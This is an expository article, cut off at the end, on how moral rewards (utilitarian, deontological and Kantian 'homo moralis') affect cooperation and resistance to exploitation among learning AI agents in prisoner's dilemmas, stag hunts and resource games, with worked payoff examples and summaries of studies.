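# Moral reward designs and stable cooperation among learning AI agents

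## Social dilemmas, moral rewards and what stable cooperation means

A social dilemma is a situation where each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, and so do firms that could each save money by polluting a common river. Computer programs that act on people's behalf can face one too. An AI agent that learns from experience to maximize only its own earnings has an incentive to take what others offer and give nothing back.

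Some researchers train such agents on a *moral reward*, which is built from a moral theory and either replaces the agent's earnings or adds to them. The theory may be utilitarian (count everyone's gains), deontological (follow a rule) or virtue-based (act kindly, or fairly). It is still unclear which of these rewards sustain cooperation in a mixed population, where agents keep learning, some exploit others, and judgements about who behaved badly are sometimes wrong.

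Agents from different makers already do business with each other. The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google first developed, lets them find each other, communicate and transact. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026, that it was in production use in supply chains, financial services and insurance, and that it had an extension for payments.

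In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market of this kind with 25 agents running on models from five makers. An agent posts a job, other agents bid, and the winner does the work with as much computing effort as it chooses to pay for. The buyer must pay half the agreed price, but decides how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the result. The seller can cheat by skimping on the work, since the buyer cannot look up its true quality before paying, and the buyer can cheat by underpaying for good work. Either one gains immediately by cheating the other, but the two may well meet again.

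### The prisoner's dilemma as a running example

The prisoner's dilemma strips such a deal down to one choice for each side, which both make at the same time: cooperate (do honest work, pay in full) or defect (skimp, underpay). Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, use payoffs that make a convenient running example:

| The agent's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
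|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

The agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) calls the first motive for defecting greed and the second fear. If both agents act on these motives, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

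Game theorists label the four payoffs R (both cooperate), S (cooperate alone), T (defect alone) and P (both defect). *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) sets out the two conditions that usually define the repeated game. The first is T > R > P > S, which here is 4 > 3 > 1 > 0. The second is 2R > T + S, here 6 > 4, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other.

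The same numbers have a simpler reading. In a *donation game*, as *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines it, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The payoffs are then b − c when both cooperate, −c for cooperating alone, b for defecting alone and 0 when both defect. With b = 3 and c = 1 that makes 2, −1, 3 and 0. Add 1 to each and the table above comes back: 3, 0, 4, 1. The extra 1 goes to everyone regardless of conduct, so it cannot affect which choice pays better. (It can matter to a moral reward computed from the ratio of two payoffs, as one of the virtue rewards is.)

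A prisoner's dilemma splits up this way only if R + P = T + S. The payoffs here meet that condition (3 + 1 = 4 + 0), but the textbook payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 do not. In this game, therefore, choosing to cooperate rather than defect always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does.

### How agents learn to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, list the parts of this process: a *state* is the situation the agent observes, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy* is its way of choosing actions in each state. Many methods also keep *value estimates*, which are running guesses at how much reward will follow in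 the long run from a given action in a given state.

For the prisoner's dilemma the state can be as small as the partner's last move. The agent then needs four value estimates: cooperate or defect, after a partner who cooperated or defected. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects one of them after every round:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

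Here Q(s,a) is the estimate for action a in state s, R is the reward received (no longer the payoff for mutual cooperation), and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose an agent values cooperating with a cooperator at 20, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both cooperate again, so it receives 3 and stays in the same state, where its highest estimate is still 20. The updated target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 20.1. If both keep cooperating, the estimate climbs towards 30.

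The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. If an agent's partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout yields 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). Defecting yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating yields more whenever γ is above 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. So even an agent with no moral reward can have reason to cooperate, provided it looks far enough ahead and its partner retaliates. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting yields more at every value of γ.

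Agents must also explore. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so designers make it act at random some of the time. In their 2024 experiments, Tennant and colleagues set this rate at 5% for moves in the dilemma. A random move is a defection half the time, so an agent with a firmly cooperative policy still defects about once in 40 rounds, and its partner cannot tell these random defections from deliberate ones.

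The difficulty grows when several agents learn at once. A value estimate summarises how the world has responded so far, and each agent's world consists largely of other agents whose policies are also changing. An agent may correctly learn that cooperating with a certain partner is worth nearly 30. If the partner then happens to defect, collects 4 instead of 3, and begins to defect more often, the first agent's estimate is out of date. As the first agent adjusts, it changes what the partner will learn next, so a pattern that lasted for a thousand rounds can still break down. The same problem can arise in larger systems, which use a neural network instead of a table to estimate values. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning.

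### Game payoff and moral reward

The update rule requires a number after each round, but the designer doesn't have to take it from the payoff table. The *game payoff*, also called extrinsic or material payoff, is what the agent earns in the game itself, which in a market means money. A moral reward is one kind of *intrinsic* reward, which the designer defines and computes separately. Q-learning works the same way with either, but when a moral reward replaces R, the value estimates measure future moral reward. Changing the reward function was the most common way to build ethics into a reinforcement learner in the literature that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed.

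Three families of moral theory supply most of the designs discussed here.

In *utilitarianism*, the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs.

*Deontological ethics* holds that some acts are duties and others are wrong, even when acting otherwise would do more good. A reward based on it penalizes an agent for breaking a stated rule, such as one against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated.

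In *virtue ethics*, the right act is the one that a person with virtues such as kindness or fairness would choose. A designer can reward one virtue or a mixture, and in some situations two virtues lead to different acts.

These rewards simplify the moral theories they draw on, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Kant, the usual reference for deontology, derived duties from reason, whereas they derive duties from a society's norms. The simplification is acceptable for studying cooperation, where what matters is the conduct a reward produces. A more practical problem is that developers may prefer different theories, or none, so an agent will meet partners trained on different rewards.

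An agent with a moral reward therefore has two scores, its moral reward and its game payoff. If its training rewards kindness and it cooperates while its partner defects, it gains moral reward and learns to cooperate again, even though its game payoff is 0 and its partner's is 4.

### Two tests of stability

Cooperation can fail because the agents learn to stop cooperating or because other agents replace them. A reward design has to sustain cooperation despite both learning and replacement.

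*Learning stability* means that agents which keep learning from their own rewards do not drift away from cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion for the stability of a pattern of actions, which specifies what every agent does in every situation it can observe. The pattern is stable if each action brings the agent strictly more expected discounted reward than any alternative would, given what the others do. Stable here means that value estimates that start close to the pattern return to it. The paper applies the criterion to self-interested agents, but the reward in the calculation can be any reward the agent trains on, so a designer who controls the reward has a good deal of control over learning stability.

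*Selection stability* means that a type of reward is not displaced when people or firms more often copy those with higher game payoffs. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, and *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) combines its two parts: preferences shape behaviour, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The danger is *invasion*, in which an initially rare type earns more than the established types and so spreads.

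AI agents do not breed, so "copying" needs an everyday meaning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions several: agents adopt the behaviour of successful peers, users take up some agents and discard others, and developers replace the models they offer. The market that Liu and colleagues built has a blunt version, since every six rounds it removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the wealthiest, with the same model and skills. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has a gentler one, in which users compare results with a random peer and sometimes switch to the peer's model and instructions. The probability of switching follows a standard formula,

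$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{peer}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

where π stands for earnings and β for how strongly a difference in earnings sways the user. At β = 0 people switch on a coin toss; at high β they nearly always follow the money.

It is hard to say how strong the pressure will be in practice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and the company varied which model represented whom in parallel runs. One model sold a broken folding bike for $38, and a stronger one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anyone who saw both prices would want the stronger model. But the employees with weaker models did not notice their disadvantage, so copying may stay slow until somebody publishes earnings or rankings. The stronger model got the higher price through ability, not exploitation, but a user who looks only at earnings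 could not tell the difference. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how far evolutionary processes will occur among AI systems.

A small example shows how the two tests differ. Ten agents each play ten rounds of the running example with every other agent. Some are kind agents, whose training rewards every act of cooperation and nothing else. The rest always defect. The example ignores random moves.

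The kind agents pass the test of learning stability easily. Cooperating brings them moral reward and defecting brings none, whatever the partner does, so no amount of bad treatment can teach them to stop. Their earnings are another matter:

| Population | Each kind agent earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 9 kind, 1 defector | 240 | 360 |
| 5 kind, 5 defectors | 120 | 240 |
| 1 kind, 9 defectors | 0 | 120 |

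The defectors are 120 ahead in every row. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* shows that in a donation game where everyone meets everyone, a cooperator in a population of N earns c + b/(N − 1) less per round than a defector, whatever the mix of the two. Here the gap is 1 + 3/9, or 4/3, per round, which adds up to 120 over 90 rounds. With a gap of 4/3 and β = 1, the switching formula gives a 79% probability that the user of a kind agent switches after comparing results with the user of a defector, and a 21% probability of a switch in the other direction. Kind agents therefore dwindle even though none of them has learned to defect. This leaves everyone worse off, since ten kind agents would earn 270 each and ten defectors earn 90 each.

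The outcome changes if the cooperative agents are *conditional cooperators*, which cooperate with those who cooperate and withhold cooperation from those who do not. In this example, they cooperate in the first round and then repeat the partner's last move. A lone defector among nine of them gets 4 once from each and 1 in every later round, for a total of 117. The conditional cooperators earn 249 each, so the defector cannot invade. Conditional cooperation is harder to start. A single conditional cooperator among nine defectors earns 81 while they earn 93 each, but two among eight defectors earn 102 each while the defectors earn 96.

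This protection depends on agents interpreting each other's moves correctly. If one of two conditional cooperators defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 4 and 0. Each then averages 2 a round instead of the 3 it earned before, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

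## Utilitarian rewards and the weight given to others' payoffs

Under a utilitarian reward, which adds the two players' payoffs together, the running example becomes:

| The agent's utilitarian reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating now earns the agent 2 more than defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 if the partner defects. The difference is b − c because the reward counts both the 1 that a cooperator gives up and the 3 that its partner gains. This removes the dilemma for the agent but not for its partner.

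A utilitarian agent therefore learns to cooperate with everyone, including defectors. In this game it acts like the kind agents described earlier, so a defector among nine of them would again finish 120 ahead. When Tennant and colleagues paired selfish and utilitarian agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents exploited the utilitarian ones in every run. Utilitarian and kind agents behave differently when cooperating lowers the combined payoff. If cooperating took 1 from an agent's own payoff and added only 0.5 to its partner's, a utilitarian agent would learn to defect, while an agent rewarded for every act of cooperation would keep cooperating.

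The agent keeps cooperating as it learns, even against a partner that always defects, because defecting would lower its return. With γ = 0.9, the value of cooperating settles at 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38.

An exception arises when punishment makes a partner behave better. Each act of cooperation, by either agent, adds 2 to the total payoff. Withholding cooperation once therefore lowers the total by 2, and each extra act of cooperation this draws from the partner raises it by 2. An agent that could foresee the improvement would have a utilitarian reason to punish. Ordinary Q-learning is poorly suited to discovering this, because its update rule treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment and the partner may improve only after learning from many rounds.

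### How much weight is enough

Adding the two payoffs gives the partner's payoff the same weight as the agent's own. A designer can choose another weight, w:

$$\text{reward} = \text{own payoff} + w \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1 it is utilitarian. The running example then looks like this:

| The agent's weighted reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
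|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 4, which means w > 1/3. Against a defector it is better if 4w > 1 + w, which also means w > 1/3. In any donation game, cooperating changes the agent's reward by −c + wb, so it is the better choice whenever

$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

This condition does not depend on the partner's move, so no value of w makes the agent cooperate only with cooperators. As w rises past 1/3, the agent switches from defecting against everyone to cooperating with everyone.

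That holds for a single round. When the game repeats and the partner retaliates, a small weight can still help. Cooperating now lowers the agent's reward by c − wb, and its partner's cooperation raises it by b − wc. Against a partner that defects forever after one defection, cooperating yields more reward than defecting if γ exceeds (c − wb)/(b − wc). For a selfish agent that threshold is 1/3, as before. At w = 0.2 it is 0.4/2.8, or 1/7, so an agent that gives less weight to future rewards can still sustain cooperation. But this depends on retaliation. Against a partner that never retaliates, the same agent gets 4 for defecting and 3.6 for cooperating, so it exploits the partner.

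The result can differ with other payoffs. With the textbook values of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the agent cooperates with a cooperator only if w > 2/3, but with a defector if w > 1/4. At w = 0.5 it therefore cooperates only with defectors, the reverse of what a designer would want. A weight can produce a conditional cooperator only if R + P is larger than T + S, that is, if cooperating brings an extra benefit when it is mutual.

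### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Some early evidence for such weights comes from the *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is easier. Each player either hunts a stag, which works only if both hunt, or forages safely alone. A player whose partner hunts does best by hunting too, so the only reason to forage is fear of hunting alone, not greed. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether making one agent prosocial could lead a pair to the better outcome.

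Peysakhovich and Lerer set the payoff at 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Suppose it is −2. A selfish agent will hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, so it will hunt if it thinks that likelihood is at least 37.5%. Pairs can therefore start with more doubt about each other and still end up hunting together. They proved that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows as either agent gives more weight to the other's payoff. If either weight is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome that learning settles on.

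In the simulations of pairs, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among the five players determined everyone's gain, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

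The effect of one prosocial agent also depended on what the agents encountered while exploring. In one grid game, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while waiting for it to mature gave 2 points to both players. Agents playing randomly often came across mature plants, so one patient agent could teach the other to wait. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent. Agents usually met it alone and learned to keep away, so one prosocial agent made little difference.

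These gains depend on a partner that cooperates when the agent does because cooperating then raises its own payoff. In the running example, the partner earns 1 more by defecting, however cooperative the agent is. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and that selfish play is better against a partner that does not adapt. Their results support prosocial weights as a way to overcome mistrust, but in the prisoner's dilemma the partner is also tempted to defect against an agent it trusts to cooperate.

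### Populations with different social value orientations

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for a person's preferred division of resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes several types. A competitive person maximizes how much more they get than others, a prosocial person maximizes the group's total, and an altruistic person maximizes the benefit to others.

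McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a reward, though not by a simple weight. They express the division of payoffs as an angle, whose tangent is the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° the shares are equal, and at 90° the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and the reward subtracts a penalty for missing it:

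$$\text{reward} = \text{own payoff} - k\,|\theta^{*} - \theta|$$

where k sets the strength of the penalty.

The running example shows how this reward differs from a weighted sum. Suppose an agent has a target of 45°, which McKee and colleagues call prosocial, and being 45° off target lowers its reward by more than 1 point. It cooperates with a cooperator, since defecting would move the angle to 0°. It defects against a defector, because payoffs of 1 each meet its target and payoffs of 0 and 4 do not. This reward therefore produces a conditional cooperator, but by rewarding equal shares rather than a high total. An agent with a target of 90° and the same penalty cooperates with everyone, as a utilitarian agent does.

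McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play one of two games. In HarvestPatch, agents pick apples, and a patch dies permanently once an agent takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. For each game, the researchers trained 12 populations in which all agents had the same target and 80 in which the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total payoff, followed by an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

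| Population | HarvestPatch: total, equality | Cleanup: total, equality |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588, 0.90 | −10, 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |

Groups of only altruists earned far more in total than selfish or prosocial groups, but the payoffs went to a few agents. Their equality score was by far the lowest in HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, it was lower than that of prosocial groups but higher than that of selfish groups, which earned almost nothing. The inequality arose because each altruist's reward depended on others getting apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so most agents came to specialize in serving the group while a few ate the apples.

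Giving agents different targets eased this problem. Across all the average targets tried, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But the mixed populations that did best contained few exploiters. Their targets averaged 75° with a standard deviation of at most 11.3°, so practically every agent cared a good deal about the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that altruists benefit from being unlike one another, though it provides only weak evidence about how they would cope with selfish agents. Altruism also might not last under selection. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of Cleanup in which altruism failed to evolve when fitness depended only on an agent's own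 reward.

### Knowing what others gain

All these rewards need the other agents' payoffs as an input. These are available in a simulation but often not in a real market. For example, a seller's agent knows the price of a job but not what the finished work is worth to the buyer. If the agent asks, the buyer has a reason to lie, because a utilitarian seller will bear a cost of 1 for anyone who claims a benefit above 1.

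One way around this is to reward agents using public information. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied agents that schedule household appliances in a market where electricity costs more when demand is high. An agent earns a bonus if it has cooperated and both its own costs and the population's are below average, which it can work out from prices and total demand. Households without such agents sometimes gained disproportionately from the cooperation of households with them.

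Two papers from October 2026 have the agent estimate the other side's gains from its own experience. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, do this in four steps:

1. During training, each agent receives a record of what the others observed and did, but not of their rewards.
2. It learns to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions.
3. It applies that prediction to the others' records, which gives the reward it would have received in their place.
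4. It feeds the estimates into an ordinary social preference, such as one that values the others' average gain.

The estimates can be part of the reward itself. But for the preference that values others' gains, it usually worked better to leave the reward unchanged and modify the learning step, so that an action gets more credit if the others then do better than the agent's own value estimates predicted.

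Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in three games. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each pull a lever, at a loss of 1, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The best possible total is therefore 17. The second game was a five-agent version of Cleanup. In the third, Commons Harvest, seven agents shared apples that regrow only if some are left. The table gives the total payoff, followed by the poorest agent's payoff, for selfish learners and for learners that value others' gains.

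| Game | Selfish | True payoffs known | Payoffs estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3, −0.3 | 17.0, −1.0 | 15.7, −1.0 |
| Cleanup | 248, 5 | 1,530, 0 | 1,286, 83 |
| Commons Harvest | 211, 28 | 657, 1 | 416, 9 |

Estimated payoffs were enough to produce cooperation in all three games, but in Commons Harvest the agents missed much of the possible gain. The model predicted rewards least accurately in that game, partly because a large penalty for being hit by another agent's beam dominated what it learned.

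The Cleanup result is another example of a high total hiding an unequal split of apples and work. With true payoffs, the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The fairest learner in that game also used estimates, but with a preference against unequal payoffs. It produced 1,353 apples, of which the poorest agent got 251, and the agents shared the cleaning about evenly. That is a better outcome by most standards, but the reward is no longer utilitarian, because it depends on how payoffs are divided as well as on their sum.

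Even the version that values others' gains is utilitarian only in a loose sense. It adds up benefits, but the changed learning step does not maximize any fixed total. Its estimates also match the others' real payoffs only if everyone values the same things equally. If an agent would gain 3 from a favour that is worth only 0.5 to its partner, it will give up 1 of its own payoff to do the favour, which lowers the total by 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild mismatch in values in Cleanup by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Those two ate about as many apples as the rest, even when the learners were given the true values, so the test could not show how much damage a wrong estimate does.

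### A guard against free-riders

Better estimates do not prevent exploitation. If anything, they help the agent benefit its exploiters more reliably. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems and uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example.

Their agent learns value estimates for each pair of moves, its own and its partner's, from its own payoffs alone. It also learns to predict how the partner will respond to each move it might make. It then looks up its own value estimate with the two roles swapped, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to its ordinary estimate. For instance, if the agent cooperates and the partner defects, its own payoff is 0 and the swapped payoff is 4. With a weight of 1 and a correct prediction, the four possible outcomes of a single round are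 valued at 6, 4, 4 and 2, as in the utilitarian table.

Trained this way against a selfish learner, the agent earned 0.7 per round and its partner earned 3.7. The partner learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that led to mutual defection when it played against itself.

To prevent this, the agent also learns a hostile policy, for which it subtracts the partner's estimated gain instead of adding it. When the partner's move brings the agent less than it would expect from a cooperative partner, the agent adds the shortfall to a running tally. Better moves reduce the tally. Once the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a set number of rounds, then clears the tally and goes back to cooperating.

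With this guard, the same kind of selfish learner learned to cooperate. The two agents together earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when two selfish learners met. The result was the same whether Morri and colleagues trained the guarded agent in advance or let it learn alongside its partner. The guard works by making defection less rewarding over time. A partner that gets 4 for defecting and then a run of 1s can learn that steady 3s are better.

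The guard was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where the difficulty is dividing the work. Total payoffs averaged 16 with the guard and 18 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method has so far covered only two players, so it is obvious whom to punish. Morri and colleagues also tested the guard on partners that learn. A partner that always defects would collect payoffs of 4 each time the agent returned to cooperation, until the tally filled up again.

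Whether the guarded agent is still utilitarian depends on whether one judges its objective or the results of its punishment. It maximizes an estimate of the joint payoff while cooperating, but while punishing it maximizes its own payoff minus its partner's, which is close to the opposite. A utilitarian could defend the punishment by its results, since a partner that changes from defecting to cooperating raises the total payoff from 4 to 6 in every later round. But the agent does not calculate this benefit; it punishes because its partner's conduct has reduced its payoff by more than a set amount, and would do so even if the partner were never going to change.

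## Deontological rewards and rules about when defection is wrong

Utilitarian rewards depend on who gains what. A deontological reward depends on whether the agent has kept to a rule, so the designer needs a rule that separates wrongful defection from excusable defection. Tennant and colleagues used a very short one in both their 2023 and 2024 experiments. It penalizes an agent for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate:

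$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects and the partner's last move was to cooperate} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set the penalty ξ at 5, a little more than an agent can earn in any round of the running example. That gives four cases:

| The agent's deontological reward | Partner cooperated last time | Partner defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates now | 0 | 0 |
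| Agent defects now | −5 | 0 |

The columns show the partner's previous move because the agent cannot see the current one before choosing. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs, so a partner cannot get extra help by exaggerating its gains.

When the reward consists only of the penalty, the penalty's size hardly matters, because any positive ξ ranks the four cases in the same order. Tennant and colleagues found in 2024 that smaller values of ξ left their overall results unchanged.

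### After a partner defects

Tennant and colleagues describe the rule as a norm of conditional cooperation, but the penalty only discourages the agent from exploiting a cooperator. It gives the agent no reason to stop cooperating with a defector.

This indifference appears in the agents' value estimates, which all started at 0 in the 2023 experiments. Under the deontological reward, the estimate for defecting after a cooperative move falls towards −5. The others stay at exactly 0, because those moves bring no penalty and the agent can always avoid one in the next round. Cooperating with a defector and defecting against it therefore remain tied however long the agent learns. The choice between them may depend on an implementation detail, such as which of two equal entries the software picks. In those experiments, the deontological agents ended up cooperating with everyone, and selfish partners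 exploited them in every run.

Cooperating when the values tie does have one advantage. Two deontological agents that do this return to earning 3 each immediately after an accidental defection, whereas two conditional cooperators would take turns retaliating.

A designer could break the tie in favour of self-protection by adding the game payoff to the penalty. After the partner cooperates, defecting would then earn 4 − 5 = −1 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates again, and 1 − 5 = −4 instead of 0 if it defects, so cooperating is better by 4 in both cases. After the partner defects, there is no penalty, and defecting is better by 1. Such an agent would cooperate with a partner that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. The penalty now has to exceed 1, the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues proposed mixed rewards of this general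 kind as future work, along with a norm of punishing defectors by defecting.

Even then, the agent would judge its partner by a single move. If the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, the rule penalizes defection just when the partner is about to defect and permits it when the partner is about to cooperate. The rule also doesn't account for why a partner defected. An agent that defects against an exploiter loses the rule's protection, just as the exploiter does. Image scoring, the simplest way of assigning reputations, has the same flaw.

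Random moves also make defectors safer partners than cooperators for a deontological agent. An agent that defects by accident once in 40 rounds loses an average of 5/40, or 0.125, per round in penalties with a steady cooperator, but nothing with a steady defector. Deontological agents did favour defectors when Tennant and colleagues let agents choose their partners.

### Judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it

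With a penalty, the designer decides in advance which acts are wrong. Kant proposed a test for working this out, the *categorical imperative*: act only on a principle that you could want everyone to follow. Two economists, Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned a version of the test into a formula. An agent that chooses strategy x against a partner's strategy y has the utility

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

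where π is the game payoff. The first term is what the agent actually earns. The second is what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's *degree of morality*, and Alger and Weibull call anyone with such preferences *homo moralis*. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish. At κ = 1 it is fully Kantian and considers only what would happen if both acted alike.

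Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) stress in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* that κ describes what a person values and that the universal rule is a thought experiment. The agent therefore doesn't have to believe that its partner will copy it.

Used as a reward in the running example, the formula gives:

| The agent's homo moralis reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 3κ |
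| Agent defects | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 4 − 3κ, and against a defector if 3κ > 1. Both conditions reduce to κ > 1/3. In any donation game, cooperating instead of defecting changes the actual payoff by −c and the hypothetical one by b − c. The change in reward is therefore −(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c), or κb − c, and the agent cooperates whenever

$$\kappa > \frac{c}{b}$$

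This is the same threshold as for the utilitarian weight w. A utilitarian agent counts the benefit b because its partner receives it, while a Kantian agent counts b because it would receive b itself if its partner acted the same way. In a donation game the two amounts are equal, so the two agents behave alike, and the Kantian agent is as easy to exploit as the utilitarian one.

Fosgerau and Weibull's consumers face a similar trade-off. In a large population, a consumer buys a polluting product only if its value to her, minus its price, exceeds κ times the environmental harm she expects it to do. If she would gain 1 from a product that does 3 worth of harm, she goes without it when κ is above 1/3. But if she knows that a tax equal to the harm goes back to the population, she buys it as a selfish person would, because the revenue would offset the damage if others bought it too. A penalty for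 buying the product would apply in both cases because it attaches to the act, whereas homo moralis cares about the consequences of a shared rule.

With other payoffs, partly moral agents can cooperate some of the time. Alger and Weibull use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, the textbook payoffs with 2 added to each. Two agents with the same κ defect if κ is at most 1/4 and cooperate if κ is at least 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is two-thirds at κ = 0.5. In the running example, both bounds are 1/3, so there is no middle range.

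### Single moves and whole strategies

So far the agent has imagined its partner copying a single move. Alger and Weibull's definition also allows the agent to imagine the partner copying its whole strategy for the repeated game, and this greatly affects how well the agent protects itself.

Take ten rounds of the running example against a partner that always defects, and compare three strategies:

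| Strategy | Actual payoff | Payoff if both used it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The conditional strategy is best because it would work as well as unconditional cooperation if everyone used it, and it loses much less to a defector. Against a partner that always cooperates, both cooperative strategies are worth 30 and constant defection 25. An agent with κ = 0.5 that chooses among these three strategies therefore exploits nobody and loses only one round to an exploiter.

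A full Kantian, with κ = 1, ignores the column of actual payoffs. It values the two cooperative strategies equally, at 30, so it faces the same tie as an agent trained on the deontological penalty. A little self-interest helps here by giving the agent a reason to prefer the strategy that is harder to exploit.

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward after each move. Computing the homo moralis reward this way produces the unconditional cooperator of the earlier table, whose partner can defect without fear of retaliation. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, found that both morality and altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain in infinitely repeated games. One reason is that moral or altruistic players may be unwilling to carry out the punishments that deter others from defecting.

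### Where Kantians and utilitarians part

In a coordination game, the two kinds of agent can choose differently. Suppose two agents each adopt payment system A or B. They get 5 each if both adopt A, 2 each if both adopt B, and nothing if their choices differ.

| Partner's choice | Utilitarian reward for A, for B | Full Kantian reward for A, for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5, 2 |
| B | 0, 4 | 5, 2 |

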